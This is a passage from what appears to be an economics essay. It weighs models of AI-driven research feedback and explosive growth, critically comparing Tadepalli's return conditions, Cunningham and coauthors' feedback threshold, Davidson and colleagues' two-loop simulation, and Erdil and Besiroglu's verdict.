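If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold research back. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and total AI labour doesn't grow. Both have to improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli expresses this as two returns, which must both be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

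capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency when the first is above 1, and more than doubles the ceiling when the second is above 1. Tadepalli estimated both from recent trends, then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the ranges in published research.

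| | Central estimate | Range covering 95% of draws | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. But the result does show that the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and happened 85% of the time in the fastest fifth.

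Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a similar rate for training. The computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. But Tadepalli needs the cost of running AI researchers, not of training them. His main evidence on that is about a year and a half of prices for openly available models that reached a given score on one science test.

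The capability estimate looks safer, but it depends on Tadepalli's bold assumption that an AI can do every research task shorter than its 50% time horizon and none that is longer. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to represent research work. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of what people still do. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing. On these figures, software progress alone would halve the human share of AI research about every seven months.

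That is probably much too fast. METR's tasks are easy to time and score, so they include little of the work that takes a researcher months. OpenAI's agents, working alone, failed at most of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks, even though the best models' benchmark horizons were already longer than that. Tadepalli allows for a larger proportion of long tasks. At the extreme of his range, with everything else at its central value, capability returns fall to about 1.4, which is still enough. But this adjustment doesn't account for an AI that also fails at short tasks.

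His model also leaves out some things that could make an explosion more likely. AI research never becomes fully automated in the model, and an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that one task.

On the other hand, the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If extra researchers can't, a company with a million AI researchers would progress barely faster than one with a thousand, unless it could also run more large experiments. Progress then might not accelerate even if both of Tadepalli's conditions held. The million researchers would also need processors that the company could otherwise use for experiments.

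### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Tadepalli's conditions concern what would eventually happen if both kinds of progress kept their past relation to research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, estimates how strong the feedback is at present. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find further algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

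(effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones) + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on the search) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. Studies of past research usually estimate that the first effect is below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates only if AI's help raises the total above 1. If the first effect were 0.6 and each of the other two were 0.7, the total would be 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1.09, and progress would accelerate. If AI's help with the search were only half as strong, the total would be about 0.85, and progress would slow down.

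Cunningham and his coauthors measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that for the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents came out, each point has made it about 9% more productive. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research 2.4 times as productive, but it would have to be four times as productive.

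The 9% comes from AI companies' reports of their engineers' productivity. The true figure may be lower, because Anthropic thinks its own staff overestimate their gains. But the effect has been getting stronger, so it could cross the threshold later. In a note published by METR (2026) in July, before the latest version of the paper, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

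The two papers are compatible because feedback can be too weak today, while people still do much of the research, and become strong enough when they do less of it. Neither paper supports the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. Even with no people left in the process, ideas could get harder to find faster than AI improved.

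### From faster AI research to faster growth

A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might at first do little for the economy. Cunningham and his coauthors distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve AI from the broad ones that most companies need. An AI could become very good at making models cheaper to train without getting any better at rewiring a building or persuading a depot manager to change shifts.

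Suppose the acceleration produced AI that could do unlimited desk work, and that desk work was half of everything people did. Output could then rise to at most four times its present level with σ at 0.5, or 2.7 times with σ at 0.3. If the economy reached that limit in ten years, growth would average 15% or 10% a year, and everyone who used to work at a desk would have to have moved to other work. Ten years of growth at 30% a year would raise output about 14-fold. For this, machines would have to take over at least 73% of human tasks with σ at 0.5, or 84% with σ at 0.3, and much of that would be physical work.

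Davidson and colleagues give a reason to expect the effects of AI research to spread further. In their model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive and helps to automate it. Take an invented example with two fields, software and chip design, in which a 10% advance in either field eventually leads to a further 6% advance in that field and 5% in the other. These figures allow for ideas getting harder to find. If each field affected only itself, its advances would shrink from 10% to 6% and then 3.6%. Because each field also helps the other, a 10% advance in both leads to a further 11% in both and then 12.1%.

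In the second loop of their model, additional economic output funds more research. Only the combined strength of the two loops has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so a field that could not sustain an acceleration by itself can still contribute to one.

This helps explain how their simulation could reach a singularity within six years. But the six years start once software research is fully automated, which Anthropic had not achieved by August 2026. The calibration also uses trends in AI progress from years when companies were greatly increasing their computing power and research staff. Keeping up that pace would depend partly on how fast the economy could build chip plants and power stations, and six years is a short time to build them.

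The simulation also automates only 5% of the work in other sectors, and this figure needs the most scrutiny. If new ideas improve only the machines and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating 5% of a sector's tasks can raise its output by at most 11%, however good the machines become. A singularity therefore needs something more, such as easier substitution between tasks, new ideas that also make people much better at their own work, or a continuing rise in the share of tasks automated.

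Davidson and colleagues' condition that automation must advance fast enough to overcome bottlenecks is demanding. If every task is essential and ideas improve only machines, output can become infinite within six years only if the human share falls to zero by then. A much slower decline, with the share halving every five years, would allow growth of 30% a year, but even that decline is about eight times the historical rate.

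Rapid improvement in software does not show that the human share of the whole economy is falling this fast. AI could take over software research within a few years while robots were still learning factory jobs one at a time. The economic loop would then be weak, because extra output would have to come from sectors where people still did most of the work.

Erdil and Besiroglu come closest to an overall verdict. They consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and slow automation, and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. Yet they consider explosive growth this century only about as likely as not, even if AI arrives that can do most or all human tasks. Several unlikely obstacles can add up to a large risk. The combined risk is smaller than it would be if the obstacles were independent, because many of the objections depend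 on the same elasticity.

Their verdict assumes nearly complete automation, so it is less informative about an economy in which people keep a large share of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu are less confident in their argument for explosive growth with partial automation. They think people might insist on human work for 5 to 10% of tasks and that an elasticity of 0.7 is realistic, which would let output rise by a factor of roughly 2,000 to 20,000. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output could rise by a factor of only 27 to 72. Even that would allow 13 to 16 years of explosive growth, if machines took over the other 90 to 95% of tasks within those years and the displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks.
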